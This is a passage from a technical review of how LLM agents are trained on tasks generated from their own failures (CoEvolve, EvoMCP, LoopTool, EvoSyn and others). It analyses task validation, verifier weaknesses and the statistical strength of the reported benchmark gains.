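2. The agent makes one rollout with the current weights and a few more with small random changes to the module.
3. The program replaces the agent's final answer in each rollout with the correct one and measures how improbable the model finds it. This is the loss, and it is lower if the rollout has turned up evidence for the correct answer.
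4. The program moves the module's weights towards the random changes that lowered the loss and away from those that raised it. It then repeats the process from step 2.
5. Once it has collected successful rollouts for many questions, it trains the shared agent to imitate them.

This gets around the lack of a gradient because two failed rollouts rarely have the same loss. An agent that finds the right article but misreads it does better than one that never finds it, even though both would get a reward of 0.

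The original agent, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, solved 67 of 304 training questions on a single attempt. With the adjusted weights, it solved 164. Lucky successes over repeated attempts explain only part of this improvement. When the original agent made 45 attempts at each question, to match the computation the method used, it solved 102, all within the first eight attempts. If each of the other 202 questions had a 1 percent success rate, the remaining 37 attempts should have solved about 60 of them. Most of these questions therefore seem to have been beyond the original agent's ability.

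On 50 difficult questions, with the same number of rollouts for each method, the original agent solved 6, reinforcement learning solved 16 and Liu and colleagues' method solved 23. When its weights were changed randomly, without using the loss as a guide, the agent solved only 5. The new solutions were also useful for training. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing and reasoning, the agent scored 19.6 before training, 20.4 after imitating its own 67 original successes, 25.2 with reinforcement learning and 28.3 after imitating the rollouts that the new method found.

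The loss can fall merely because a change to the weights makes the model more inclined to give the correct answer, regardless of what it has read. The rollout would then count as a success, but the agent would learn little about research from it. The improvement on GAIA suggests that this is not the main effect. The method also needs a short reference answer. The Spotify task ends with a changed list of songs, not an answer, so CoEvolve would need a different loss.

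Other researchers change the weights at random only to make rollouts more varied. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise*, argue that this keeps a long chain of reasoning more coherent than adding randomness to each word, because the same change applies throughout the rollout. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) compares one such method, 3PO, with GRPO on the same problems. More groups of rollouts went from unanimous results under GRPO to mixed results under 3PO than the reverse. Methods that only made word choice more random did not produce this net gain in mixed groups.

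### Borderline results and edge cases

"Boundary" has a second meaning in software testing, where a boundary case is an input at the limit of what a program should handle, such as an empty file or the largest permitted payment. Whether an input is a boundary case depends on the task, whereas a borderline success rate depends on the agent, so a task can easily have one without the other. A request to like every song in an empty queue is a boundary case, but an agent may get it right every time because there is nothing to do. An ordinary queue of forty songs may give mixed results if the agent sometimes fails to fetch the second page.

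CoEvolve's trigger measures only the agent's results, but its instructions to the explorer model mix the two meanings of "borderline". They describe the agent's performance as borderline, then call for testing boundary conditions, trying slightly different parameters, focusing on what separates success from failure and collecting examples at several levels of difficulty. Focusing on what separates success from failure fits the signal best, but the explorer is poorly placed to do it. As Yang and colleagues describe the process, a language model summarises each marked rollout separately, so that model doesn't see a success and a failure of the same task side by side.

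One of their example tasks from BFCL shows how this can go wrong. It asks the agent to create a non-empty file, copy it and check that both versions match. The proposed solution writes a sentence into the file calling it test content for "boundary case exploration". The task repeats words from the instructions, but copying a short text file is not an edge case, and nothing indicates that the agent finds it borderline.

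The documentation of an app's functions is a better source of edge cases than the agent's success rate, because it lists limits, optional inputs and error messages. A language model could write tasks around these whether or not the agent has had trouble with them. Eight rollouts of each task would then show which ones the agent needs to practise.

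## Turning a signal into new training tasks

A signal marks a rollout of an existing task, and that rollout could lead to many new tasks. CoEvolve leaves the choice to language models, which explain the rollout, explore around it and write up what they find. The models can stray from the original weakness at any of these steps, so an accurate signal can still lead to a useless task.

### From a marked rollout to recorded interactions

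Suppose the agent has to like every song on a Spotify album, a task it completed a few updates ago. This time it tries to like songs that are already on the user's list, misreads the error messages and stops early. CoEvolve gives this rollout a forgetting signal.

A language model then receives the name of the signal and the full record of the rollout, including the request, every action and everything the environment returned. It writes a short summary of the attempt and uses it to derive a likely cause of the failure, the behaviour to explore again, concrete objectives and a list of mistakes to avoid. Its instructions require it to base every statement on the record. For the album rollout, the cause might be that the agent never fetched the list of liked songs, and one objective might be to try the functions that read and change that list.

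The explorer model starts several separate runs from this analysis so that they can take different directions. Each run lasts several steps. At each step, the explorer gives a reason, takes one action and receives the result. The program stores the action, the result and the run number. If the analysis identifies the wrong step of the rollout as the problem, every run starts from that mistake.

AgentEvolver's explorer doesn't have such an analysis. Zhai and colleagues measure a task's difficulty by how many objects, attributes and operations its solution involves, whereas CoEvolve's signals depend on how the agent performs.

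Collecting new tasks takes little time compared with training. Yang and colleagues report 811 seconds per round of collection on AppWorld and 480 seconds on BFCL. The twelve rounds in a full run take up 10 percent of the total time on AppWorld and 13 percent on BFCL. These figures leave out the price of calls to the explorer, which is a large commercial model by default.

### The three exploration prompts

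The explorer's instructions depend on the signal:

| Signal | Description of the agent | Instructions to the explorer |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | It used to succeed at this type of task and now fails | Practise the exact operations in the analysis, vary their parameters, connect them to related operations, and build up from simple to complex uses |
| Rare event | It met a rare scenario and needs more exposure to it | Explore variations of the scenario, try other combinations of parameters, test edge cases, and collect varied examples |
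| Boundary | Its performance is close to the line between success and failure | Explore boundary conditions, try similar tasks with slightly different parameters, look for what separates success from failure, and collect examples at several levels of difficulty |

All three prompts ask for varied parameters, and two ask for edge cases or boundary conditions, so an explorer given the album analysis might do much the same with the rare-event prompt as with the forgetting prompt. The differences between the resulting tasks probably come mostly from the analysis and from which rollouts the signals select. Giving the explorer the same analyses with a single general prompt could test this. Yang and colleagues' ablations remove a signal entirely, so they can't separate the effect of its prompt from the effect of the rollouts it marks.

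### Writing the request and the solution

After exploration, the program groups the stored steps by the task they came from. A language model reads each group and looks for goals that the explorer achieved. For each goal, it writes a request, a criterion for completion and a sequence of actions that solves the task. Some sequence must already have worked during exploration, which prevents the model from inventing functions. The instructions about length conflict because they ask for the shortest sequence that completes the task, but also for as many steps as possible and at least three.

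One task produced this way is the Spotify task, in which the agent likes every queued song that the user hasn't already liked. Yang and colleagues show it beside an original AppWorld task, which asks how many people follow the artist of the song now playing. The original takes eight steps, in which the agent logs in, finds the function that returns the current song, looks up the artist and reports the number of followers. The agent uses each piece of information to find the next, and the answer is a single number.

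Five of the new task's eleven steps only read documentation. The task is harder mainly because the agent has to compare two lists and then change the user's account, so an agent that retrieves everything correctly can still mark the wrong songs as liked.

Yang and colleagues present such tasks as evidence that feedback leads to more complex practice, and they find that new BFCL tasks also tend to take more steps than the original ones. But the instruction to include as many steps as possible would lengthen the tasks anyway. To show that the signals add complexity, they would need to compare the new tasks with ones the same models wrote without any signals.

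The Spotify task may also be easier than it looks. Liking a song twice leaves the list of liked songs unchanged, so if the app accepts a second like, an agent that likes the whole queue without checking will end up with the same list as one that first compares the queue with the liked songs. A verifier that checks only the final list would reward both agents, and the first would get no practice at the comparison.

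### Running the task before admission

Each new task has to pass a test before it joins the training set. The program sets up the environment and gives an LLM agent both the request and the proposed solution to carry out. A language model then checks whether the agent called the right functions with the right inputs in a sensible order, whether the result is correct, and whether any essential step failed or was missing. The model is told to ignore messages about timeouts and invalid actions, because a timeout probably caused both, so a solution with an action that really is invalid may get through.

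CoEvolve also keeps a task if the judge marks the attempt as a failure but the environment returns a positive reward. In an environment with partial rewards, this admits tasks whose proposed solution only partly works. That can be reasonable, since GRPO doesn't need a solution and the request may still be sound. CoEvolve's training uses rewards of 0 and 1, so a positive reward means the environment scored the attempt as a success, and the rule accepts a task if either the judge or the environment passes it.

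Accepting a task that passes either check keeps more good tasks than requiring both, but also admits more bad ones. Suppose each check is wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of the other. Accepting on either check then loses 1 percent of the good tasks and admits 19 percent of the bad ones, while requiring both loses 19 percent of the good tasks and admits 1 percent of the bad ones.

Even a correct verdict applies to only one run with one user's data. The Spotify solution fetches the liked songs with a single call. If the app returned long lists one page at a time, it would work for a user with few liked songs but could fail for one with hundreds.

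To measure the value of the test, Yang and colleagues trained an agent, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, on new tasks without using the test. The table also gives the scores for plain GRPO on the fixed set of synthetic tasks.

| Training | AppWorld | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the fixed synthetic set | 28.57 | 58.0 |
| CoEvolve without validation | 27.38 | 58.5 |
| CoEvolve | 35.71 | 63.0 |

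Without validation, adding new tasks did not improve on plain GRPO, which uses none. On AppWorld's 168 test tasks, the agent solved 46 without validation, 48 with plain GRPO and 60 with the full method. The difference between 46 and 48 is too small to show that unvalidated tasks do harm, but the drop from 60 to 46 is substantial. On BFCL, the agent solved nine fewer tasks out of 200 without validation than with the full method.

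The size of the loss suggests that some faulty tasks had a wrong solution or criterion and so rewarded the wrong behaviour. Yang and colleagues report that the pass rate of tasks written from signals rose from 71 to 85 percent during training and then settled at 80 percent. If this is the share that passed validation, 15 to 29 percent of the unchecked tasks were faulty. An impossible task gives no gradient and wastes its place in the batch. If all the faulty tasks were of this kind, they would waste about a fifth or a quarter of the new practice, which should not remove the whole benefit.

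### Changing a task and its verifier together

CoEvolve's test shows that a solution can pass, but not that a wrong one would fail. *EvoMCP* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) checks both. Its agents use outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between language models and tools. The system starts from tasks that already have a working verifier instead of writing tasks from scratch. It changes the request, the environment's data, or both, and updates the verifier to match.

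The agent first attempts a set of tasks, and the system profiles what the agent can and can't do. A planner then chooses a target behaviour and a suitable starting task. It can aim to retain a skill, correct a weakness or explore a behaviour that there is little evidence about. Retaining a skill resembles the forgetting signal, and exploring a behaviour resembles the rare-event signal.

One starting task uses logs from five training runs of a language model. The original request is to find the run with the shortest responses at the end of training and list its measurements at several checkpoints. The new request uses the same logs, but the agent has to find the run with the shortest responses at each of six checkpoints, which means comparing all five runs six times. Before using the task, the system tested the new verifier on two correct answers and seven incorrect ones. The verifier accepted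 both correct answers and rejected all the incorrect ones, including the table that would have satisfied the old request.

The same kind of test would show whether CoEvolve's Spotify task has the possible flaw. A developer could add a rollout in which the agent likes every song in the queue without checking the user's list. If the verifier passed it, the developer would have to change the verifier or accept that the task doesn't make the agent practise the comparison.

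Gao and colleagues measured how often a task makes the agent practise the target behaviour. A task counts only if it can't be solved without that behaviour, the environment contains what the behaviour needs, and the verifier tests for it. Across 2,400 pairs of tasks, 27.8 percent of the starting tasks and 85.7 percent of the adapted ones met this standard. Yang and colleagues give no equivalent figure for CoEvolve, so we don't know how many of its new tasks make the agent work on the weakness that led to them.

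A language model, GLM-5.2, judged each of these pairs twice, with the order of the tasks swapped and no indication of which one was adapted. A task counted only if both assessments agreed and cited evidence. These precautions make the figure for adapted tasks fairly credible, but the comparison exaggerates the benefit of adaptation, because the planner picked the starting tasks as material to modify and their verifiers were not written with the target in mind. A stronger comparison would use tasks that a model wrote freely for the same targets.

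The adapted tasks were also harder. The success rate of the teacher, a stronger model that provides demonstrations, fell from 89.7 to 78.9 percent, while that of the agent in training fell from 75.5 to 54.7 percent. The gap between them grew from 14 to 24 points, which leaves the agent more to learn from the teacher. Faulty tasks may explain some of the teacher's failures, but the system admits a task only after the teacher produces a demonstration that passes the verifier. In the first round, 78 percent of candidate tasks were valid, and 68 percent of candidate task-demonstration pairs entered the training set.

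This method can only produce tasks similar to those it starts with. CoEvolve's explorer can find an action that no existing task uses, but a language model then has to write the task and a way to check it from scratch.

### Building new examples around a wrong call

Both methods start by working out why the agent failed at a task with many steps. This is easier when each example contains a single decision. *LoopTool* (Zhang, Jiao et al., 2025) splits conversations into such examples, each with a list of tools, the conversation so far and a correct tool call. After a round of GRPO, the model answers every training example once, always choosing its most likely next word.

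If the model's call differs from the reference, a judge compares them:

- If the model is wrong, the example becomes a starting point for new ones.
- If the reference is wrong, the model's call replaces it, and the corrected example also becomes a starting point.
- If both are right, the example stays only if the model was unsure of its answer.
- If both are wrong, the program discards the example.

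For each starting point, a generator receives the right call, the wrong call and an analysis of the error. It then writes four new examples that pose the same difficulty in different situations. For instance, if the model confused the start and end dates of a hotel booking, the new examples might involve date ranges for car hire or a conference. CoEvolve analyses single rollouts, so it doesn't directly compare a right call with a wrong one.

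The ablations test whether such variants are better than repeating the failed examples. Yang and colleagues did not make this comparison when they tested CoEvolve. The table gives overall accuracy on BFCL version 3, including the single-turn categories that the CoEvolve tests do not cover. The score before the second round was 71.20.

| Training data | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 73.00 | 74.34 |
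| Failed examples repeated instead of new ones | 72.38 | 73.43 |
| No new examples | 71.50 | 73.12 |
| No check of the reference calls | 71.30 | 72.61 |

Writing variants did better than repetition in both rounds, but by less than a point. In the second round, repetition alone gave more than half the benefit of the new examples. For an agent that acts over many steps, variants take more work to write and are more likely to contain errors, so a small advantage may not always justify them.

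Checking the references mattered more. Without this check, the second round improved the score by only 0.10 points instead of 1.80. Removing CoEvolve's validation had a similar effect, although the two checks work differently. In both systems, nearly all of the benefit of new data depended on removing or correcting faulty examples.

LoopTool also has a substitute for the boundary signal that needs only one answer per example instead of eight. It keeps some examples that the model answered correctly but with low confidence, measured by the average probability of the words it wrote. Replacing these examples with random correct ones lowered the score by 0.69 points in the second round and 0.84 in the third.

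### Expanding what the system can generate

A system that writes tasks from categories such as "refund" or "flight change" may have no way to specify the kind of task an agent needs. If an agent fails refund tasks because it loses track after several changes to a booking, more refund tasks may not help. *Know What You Don't Know* (Yang, Ping and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoSyn, a system that keeps a list of properties it can control when it writes tasks. Each property has a name, a set of possible values and a rule for how it affects the task. The list might include the user's goal, the relevant company policy and the expected outcome.

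After each round, the system tests the agent on a separate set of tasks. If a property on the list describes a weakness found in the test, the system writes more tasks with the relevant values of that property. Otherwise it adds a property to the list, at most one per round. A new property must be supported by evidence, differ from those already listed and be something the task writer can control.

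On CAR-Bench, a test of assistants that operate a car's functions, the agent's failures after the first round were mostly on tasks that required many changes to the car's settings. The system added the number of changes as a task property and wrote more tasks that required many of them. In the next test, the agent still struggled with tasks that required looking up a lot of information before acting, so the system added the number of look-ups as another property. The agent's success rate rose from 60.7 to 65.5 and then 72.6 percent. With the same starting data but without these revisions, it rose from 60.7 to 62.7 percent and then fell to 61.3 percent.

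Yang, Ping and colleagues also asked the system for new properties without showing it the agent's results. It suggested six, and neither of the two adopted properties was among them. This is limited evidence that seeing the results helps, because the adopted properties came from the version that saw them, and the six alternatives might have worked just as well in training. Removing the component that revises the list was a better test. It lowered the success rate from 72.6 to 63.3 percent on CAR-Bench and from 71.3 to 67.3 percent on a set of airline tasks. Some of this benefit may reflect a poor initial list, since a developer could easily have included the number of changes from the start.

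EvoSyn's admission test is stricter than CoEvolve's. The system replays each proposed solution from the original state, and the solution must earn the full reward. If it fails, a language model may repair it at most twice, and each repaired version must pass the same test.

*Towards On-Policy Data Evolution for Visual-Native Multimodal Deep Search Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) revises the whole process of writing tasks in a similar way. The agents answer questions by searching the web and examining images. When a task turns out badly, the system traces the fault to the stage that caused it. For example, if a question is ambiguous, the system changes how it writes questions, and if a fact is unsupported, it changes how it searches for material. The system also adapts the tasks to the agent's ability. Hard and expert tasks made up 62 percent of the set for a model with 8 billion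 parameters and 94 percent for one with 30 billion.

All of these systems depend on the environments available to them. CoEvolve can't write a task about hotel bookings in AppWorld if no app there takes them. *Agent-World* (2026) builds new environments as well as new tasks. An agent collects data on a topic from the web and organises it into a database, and a coding agent writes tools to read and change the data. The collection has 1,978 environments and 19,822 tools. During training, the system looks for gaps in the abilities of the agent being trained and expands the tasks and environments to cover them.

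One method in *Agent-World* starts with a sequence of tool calls and then writes a task to match. The system links tools by how much one depends on another's output, then takes a random path that favours strong links. A path might create an order, look up its details and then change the delivery address. A language model drafts a request that this sequence would satisfy, without naming any of the tools. The system then runs the sequence, and the model uses the recorded results to refine the request. This ensures that the task has a working solution. The check on the tools is weaker, since each tool only has to pass more than half of its unit tests. The coding agent writes both the tools and the tests, so some failures will be the fault of the test, but a tool with a real error can also pass.

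### How much depends on a stronger model

CoEvolve uses GRPO to train the agent on its own rollouts, so the explorer affects what the agent practises but the agent never imitates it. However, the default explorer, Qwen3-Max, can find solutions and write sound tasks that the agent could not. Yang and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing the explorer while keeping the same 4-billion-parameter agent. Each explorer wrote both the initial and later tasks. They evaluated the agent on BFCL, where it scored 26.5 before training.

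| Explorer | Initial tasks only | With feedback | Gain from feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53.0 | 56.5 | 3.5 |
| Qwen-Plus | 54.0 | 59.5 | 5.5 |
| Qwen-Max | 58.0 | 63.0 | 5.0 |

The first row is the closest to self-improvement, because the explorer is the same small model as the agent. The score rose by 30 points, about four fifths of the 36.5-point gain with the strongest explorer. Most of the 30 points came from practising on the initial tasks. Feedback added 3.5 points, or seven of the 200 test tasks, which is less than the 5 points gained by switching to the strongest explorer without feedback.

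The gains from feedback are too similar to show that a better explorer makes better use of the signals. The result may also not hold on AppWorld, where the small model solves only 17 percent of the test tasks before training and would probably find less when exploring alone. Yang and colleagues do not say whether the small model also analysed the rollouts and judged the new tasks. If a larger model did, the result in the first row still relied on outside help.

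EvoMCP and EvoSyn rely on stronger models more directly, because their agents learn to imitate successful demonstrations. In EvoSyn, the agent's final score depends closely on the model that produced its data. The agent has 8 billion parameters and started with an average of 39.4 percent on four sets of tasks.

| Model that produced the data | Its own score | Agent's score after training |
|---|---|---|
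| Qwen3-30B | 57.1 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.8 | 71.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.3 | 77.8 |

The agent slightly outperformed the two weaker models and fell short of the strongest. An agent can beat its teacher because the system discards the teacher's failures, so the agent imitates only the teacher's successes. LoopTool's 8-billion-parameter model also outscored the 32-billion-parameter model that generated and judged its data, by 74.93 to 69.25 on BFCL, but it learned by GRPO rather than imitation.

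A stronger model therefore helps but isn't essential, at least where the environment or a reference answer can reveal mistakes. This matters most to developers of the strongest models, who have no better model to use as the explorer. For them, the 3.5-point gain in the first row of CoEvolve's test is more relevant than the 5-point gain with Qwen-Max.

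## How much the signals improve agents in controlled tests

Yang and colleagues report their largest gains for CoEvolve, between 15.6 and 19.4 points, when they compare a fully trained agent with the same model before training. Most of that improvement comes from ordinary practice without the signals. Tests that change one part of the system at a time show gains of a few points, and few are large enough on their own to rule out luck.

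### CoEvolve compared with ordinary GRPO

Yang and colleagues trained three Qwen models, with 4, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Each headline figure is the average of a model's BFCL score and four AppWorld scores, which measure task and scenario completion on the normal and challenge sets. A single score can account for much of a gain in this average. The 7-billion-parameter model's BFCL score rose from 13.5 to 61.5, which accounts for about half of its 19.4-point average gain.

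A better baseline is the same model trained with GRPO on the fixed set of synthetic tasks that CoEvolve starts with. The table shows scores on AppWorld's normal test set and on BFCL.

| Model and test | Untrained | GRPO | CoEvolve | Gain over GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AppWorld | 1.19 | 26.78 | 27.98 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, AppWorld | 16.67 | 28.57 | 35.71 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, AppWorld | 31.55 | 48.81 | 54.76 | 6.0 |
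| Qwen2.5-7B, BFCL | 13.5 | 56.0 | 61.5 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26.5 | 58.0 | 63.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, BFCL | 43.5 | 64.0 | 67.0 | 3.0 |

Averaged over the six rows, CoEvolve beats the untrained model by 29.5 points and GRPO by 4.6, so GRPO's practice on a fixed set of tasks provides about 84 percent of the improvement. All the scores are multiples of 1/168 on AppWorld and 1/200 on BFCL, which matches the sizes of the two tests. CoEvolve therefore solves 2 to 12 more tasks than GRPO on AppWorld and 6 to 11 more on BFCL.

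This baseline is also rather weak because the fixed set is small. A run of 120 updates with 32 tasks each repeats a set of 100 tasks about 38 times. On AppWorld, the GRPO agent's score rose from 17 to 29 percent during training and then fell to 23 percent, while CoEvolve's rose from 21 to 35. The 28.57 in the table matches GRPO's peak, so the gap at the end of training was closer to 12 points than to 7. An agent with little left to learn from its training set would probably benefit from almost any new tasks.

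Collecting new tasks takes a modest amount of extra time, equal to about 11 percent of the time for the rest of the run on AppWorld and 15 percent on BFCL. Spending that time on further GRPO updates would probably not have closed the gap on AppWorld, since GRPO's score there was already falling.

The 4-billion-parameter model improved from 7.9 to 17.0 percent on AppWorld's challenge set, which includes unfamiliar apps. Yang and colleagues give no GRPO scores for this set, so we don't know how much of the gain GRPO alone would have produced.

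### Household chores and online shopping

Yang and colleagues also tested the 4-billion-parameter model in two environments that don't involve calling an app's functions. In ALFWorld, the agent types commands to do household chores, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. In WebShop, it searches a simulated online shop, and its score depends on how well the product it chooses matches the request.

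The comparison includes three other ways of learning from experience. With Reflexion, the agent writes notes about its failures, but its weights stay fixed. ReST trains a model on its own best attempts. Curriculum learning orders the practice tasks, usually from easy to hard.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | AppWorld | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30.00 | 5.00 | 16.67 | 26.5 |
| Reflexion | 35.00 | 10.50 | 18.45 | 31.0 |
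| Curriculum learning | 78.57 | 78.60 | 29.17 | 54.5 |
| ReST | 77.94 | 77.20 | 32.74 | 52.0 |
| GRPO | 77.85 | 75.00 | 28.57 | 58.0 |
| CoEvolve | 82.86 | 80.60 | 35.71 | 63.0 |

CoEvolve beats GRPO by 5.0 points on ALFWorld and 5.6 on WebShop, similar to its margin on BFCL. Its lead over the best alternative in each column is smaller, at 2.0 to 5.0 points. All but one of the ALFWorld scores are consistent with a test of 140 tasks. If the test was that size, CoEvolve completed six more tasks than curriculum learning. On AppWorld, ReST achieved more than half of CoEvolve's gain over GRPO without using any of the three signals.

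These results suggest that the whole loop works outside function calling. They don't show that the signals are the reason it works, because Yang and colleagues did not test a version without signals in either environment.

### Signals compared with random exploration

Unlike GRPO, CoEvolve adds new tasks during training and uses signals to choose them. To separate the effects of these changes, Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model with new tasks from random exploration. The table shows the results for each step, with the number of test tasks solved in brackets.

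| Training | AppWorld | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.67 (28) | 26.5 (53) |
| Fixed synthetic tasks | 28.57 (48) | 58.0 (116) |
| Plus tasks from random exploration | 30.36 (51) | 60.5 (121) |
| Tasks from signals instead | 35.71 (60) | 63.0 (126) |

The most direct test of the signals compares them with random exploration. The signals add nine solved tasks on AppWorld and five on BFCL, or 3.9 points on average. They account for three quarters of CoEvolve's lead over GRPO on AppWorld and half of it on BFCL, and random exploration accounts for the rest.

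The comparison does not rule out two other explanations. Yang and colleagues do not say whether both versions added the same number of tasks, and a version may do better simply because it adds more. When the explorer model works from a signal, it also receives a written analysis of a real rollout, which might help it write better tasks even if no signal had marked that rollout. Giving the explorer analyses of randomly chosen rollouts would test this.

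### Which signal contributes most

In a further set of tests on the same model, Yang and colleagues removed one signal at a time.

| Version | AppWorld | BFCL | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 35.71 | 63.0 | – |
| Without forgetting signals | 30.36 | 60.0 | 4.18 |
| Without boundary signals | 33.33 | 61.0 | 2.19 |
| Without rare-event signals | 33.92 | 60.5 | 2.15 |

(The text of the paper puts the last two losses at 1.6 to 1.9 points, which doesn't agree with its own table.)

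Boundary signals are the most common kind on both benchmarks, yet removing them lowers performance only about half as much as removing forgetting signals. This may be partly because a failed rollout of a borderline task can be marked as both boundary and forgetting. Without the boundary signal, the explorer would still receive those failures, labelled as forgetting.

Without forgetting signals, the AppWorld score falls to 30.36, the same as with random exploration, and the BFCL score is one task lower than with random exploration. At face value, boundary and rare-event signals together are no better than no signals. But removing either of them while keeping forgetting signals also lowers the score. Both results could be true if boundary and rare-event signals help only in combination with forgetting signals, though there is no obvious reason why that would be the case.

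Luck is a simpler explanation for why the three losses add up to 8.5 points, more than twice the 3.9 points that all the signals together gain over random exploration. These comparisons all use the same run of the full system, so if that run happened to score well, all the losses look too large. If luck raised its score by two points, the true losses would be about 2.2 points for forgetting signals and 0.2 for each of the other two.

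Agents solved 15 fewer tasks across the two benchmarks when the forgetting signal was removed, and eight fewer when either of the other two was removed. These results suggest that the forgetting signal matters most, but a difference of seven tasks out of 368 is too small to establish this.

Yang and colleagues also report that the number of signals fell from 269 to 204 during training, which they interpret as the agent overcoming its weaknesses. That is plausible, since a mastered task gives no forgetting or boundary signal. But neither does a task the agent always fails, so harder new tasks could also have lowered the count.

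### How much of the gain could be luck

For the 4-billion model, Yang and colleagues report how often CoEvolve and GRPO succeed on the same test tasks.

| Test | Both solve | Only CoEvolve solves | Only GRPO solves | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 32 | 28 | 16 | 92 |
| BFCL | 106 | 20 | 10 | 64 |

Only tasks on which the two agents differ help show which is better, and AppWorld has 44 of these. If the agents were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any such task, and a split at least as uneven as 28 to 16, in either direction, would occur about 10 percent of the time. The same is true of the 20 to 10 split on BFCL. Pooling the two benchmarks gives 48 to 26, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.5 percent of the time.

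These figures somewhat overstate the strength of the evidence. AppWorld's tasks come in scenarios of three, and an agent that solves one task in a scenario will often solve the others. The calculation also accounts only for chance in the choice of test tasks. Training the same model with a different random seed would produce a different agent, and Yang and colleagues report no repeated runs.

Tests of other settings give some idea of how much runs can vary. The table shows BFCL scores for different intervals between collections of new tasks, including the default of 10 updates.

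| Updates between collections | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL score | 62.0 | 58.0 | 63.0 | 57.5 | 58.0 |

Scores probably vary by several points from run to run, since it is hard to see why collecting tasks every five updates should be worse than collecting them every two or every ten. The default interval has the highest score of the five tested, and three of the others are no better than GRPO's 58.0. The average across all five intervals is 59.7, which would reduce CoEvolve's lead from 5.0 points to 1.7. Choosing a setting by its test score tends to exaggerate the gain.

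The AppWorld result holds up better. Intervals of 5, 10 and 20 updates give 35.71, 35.12 and 33.93, so even the lowest is nine tasks above GRPO. (The main results list 35.71 for AppWorld, although the default interval gives 35.12 here, a difference of one task.)

The size of the initial task set seems to matter at least as much as the signals. On AppWorld, CoEvolve scores 26.79 when it starts with 50 tasks, 35.12 with 100 and 38.10 with 200. With 50, it scores lower than GRPO does with the standard set. Going from 50 to 100 initial tasks adds 14 solved tasks, while using signals instead of random exploration adds nine. On BFCL, however, the score peaks at 100 initial tasks and falls to 58.0 with 500. Without GRPO results for the other sizes, it is unclear whether a larger fixed set would remove the need for new tasks.

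The strongest evidence for the loop as a whole is that CoEvolve beats GRPO in all eight comparisons, including those on ALFWorld and WebShop. Two of the eight involve the model and benchmarks that Yang and colleagues used to compare settings. If the methods were equally good, one or the other would win all six remaining comparisons by chance only once in 32 times. This calculation allows for variation between training runs, provided that each comparison used separate runs.

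The evidence that signals are better than random exploration is weaker, because it comes from one model on two benchmarks. Yang and colleagues do not break this comparison down by task, but if the agents differ on as many tasks as in the comparison with GRPO, chance alone would produce a lead of 14 tasks about 13 percent of the time. The signals probably help, but these results are as consistent with a true gain of one point as with a gain of five.

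### EvoMCP: feedback from the test itself

EvoMCP adapts existing tasks to an agent's weaknesses. Gao and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters for three rounds, each using 2,400 successful demonstrations by a stronger model for the agent to imitate. The table compares the full method with repeated training on a fixed set of demonstrations, and with a version that chose and wrote tasks without seeing the agent's results. All three benchmarks test tool use through MCP.

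| Version | Toolathlon | MCPMark | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.9 | 56.7 | 61.0 |
| Round 1, fixed demonstrations | 40.8 | 57.4 | 65.8 |
| Round 1, without the agent's results | 42.2 | 58.2 | 66.4 |
| Round 1, full method | 46.6 | 60.6 | 68.4 |
| Round 3, fixed demonstrations | 39.8 | 58.2 | 67.2 |
| Round 3, full method | 53.4 | 66.9 | 73.6 |

Over three rounds, the full method gained 10.2 to 16.5 points. Withholding the agent's results in the first round lowered scores by 2.0 to 4.4 points. That test is better designed than CoEvolve's comparison with random exploration in one respect, because both versions trained on the same number of demonstrations. The losses are still small in absolute terms. The Toolathlon scores are consistent with a test of about 100 tasks, so 4.4 points there is four or five tasks.

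Fixed demonstrations gave almost no further improvement after the first round, while the full method kept improving the agent. This resembles the GRPO agent that stopped gaining from its 100 tasks. But Gao and colleagues withheld the agent's results only in the first round, so the full method's growing lead could come from having new tasks rather than from choosing them well.

A more serious problem is that the feedback comes from the same benchmark tasks used to score the agent. Gao and colleagues explain in an appendix that, after each round, the agent's results on these tasks guide the choice of new training tasks. The system then scores the new agent on the same benchmark tasks.

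In one example from Gao and colleagues, a task asks for the cheapest apartment and the average rent among apartments built after 2010. The untrained agent included those built in 2010, which gave 12 apartments instead of 11 and the wrong average. Gao and colleagues describe handling such limits correctly as a learning target. After training, the agent got the limit right on that same task. It may have learned to handle limits in general, but the score can't show this, because the test consists of the tasks on which the system had already observed the agent fail.

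The agent imitates demonstrations of other tasks, so it isn't trained on the answers. But the process resembles a tutor reading a student's marked exam, setting exercises on every mistake and then giving the same exam again. The student's mark will rise by more than it would on a new exam of equal difficulty. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure improvement with feedback from the benchmarks.

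The problem affects the comparisons as well as the overall gains. The version without the agent's results lacked information about both the agent's weaknesses and the test's contents. The loss of 2.0 to 4.4 points reflects both, so it probably overstates how much feedback would help on unfamiliar tasks. Half of each benchmark could have supplied the feedback and the other half the scores. The system sets aside some variants of its environments for evaluation, but the paper gives no benchmark-style scores on them. CoEvolve avoids this particular problem because its signals come from rollouts of training tasks.

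Gao and colleagues also followed 302 unchanged MCP-Atlas tasks over the first two rounds. The agent solved 65 that it had failed before training and failed 34 that it had solved, for a net gain of 31. It failed 18 percent of the tasks it had previously solved, even though retaining skills is one of the planner's aims. Some of these failures are probably due to chance, since one failed attempt is weak evidence that the agent has lost a skill.

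### SEAL: feedback without new tasks

An agent's failures can also guide its training without changing the set of tasks. In *SEAL*, Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave two versions of an agent the same 400 training tasks from BFCL and the same number of rollouts. One version used plain GRPO, while the other also diagnosed every failure.

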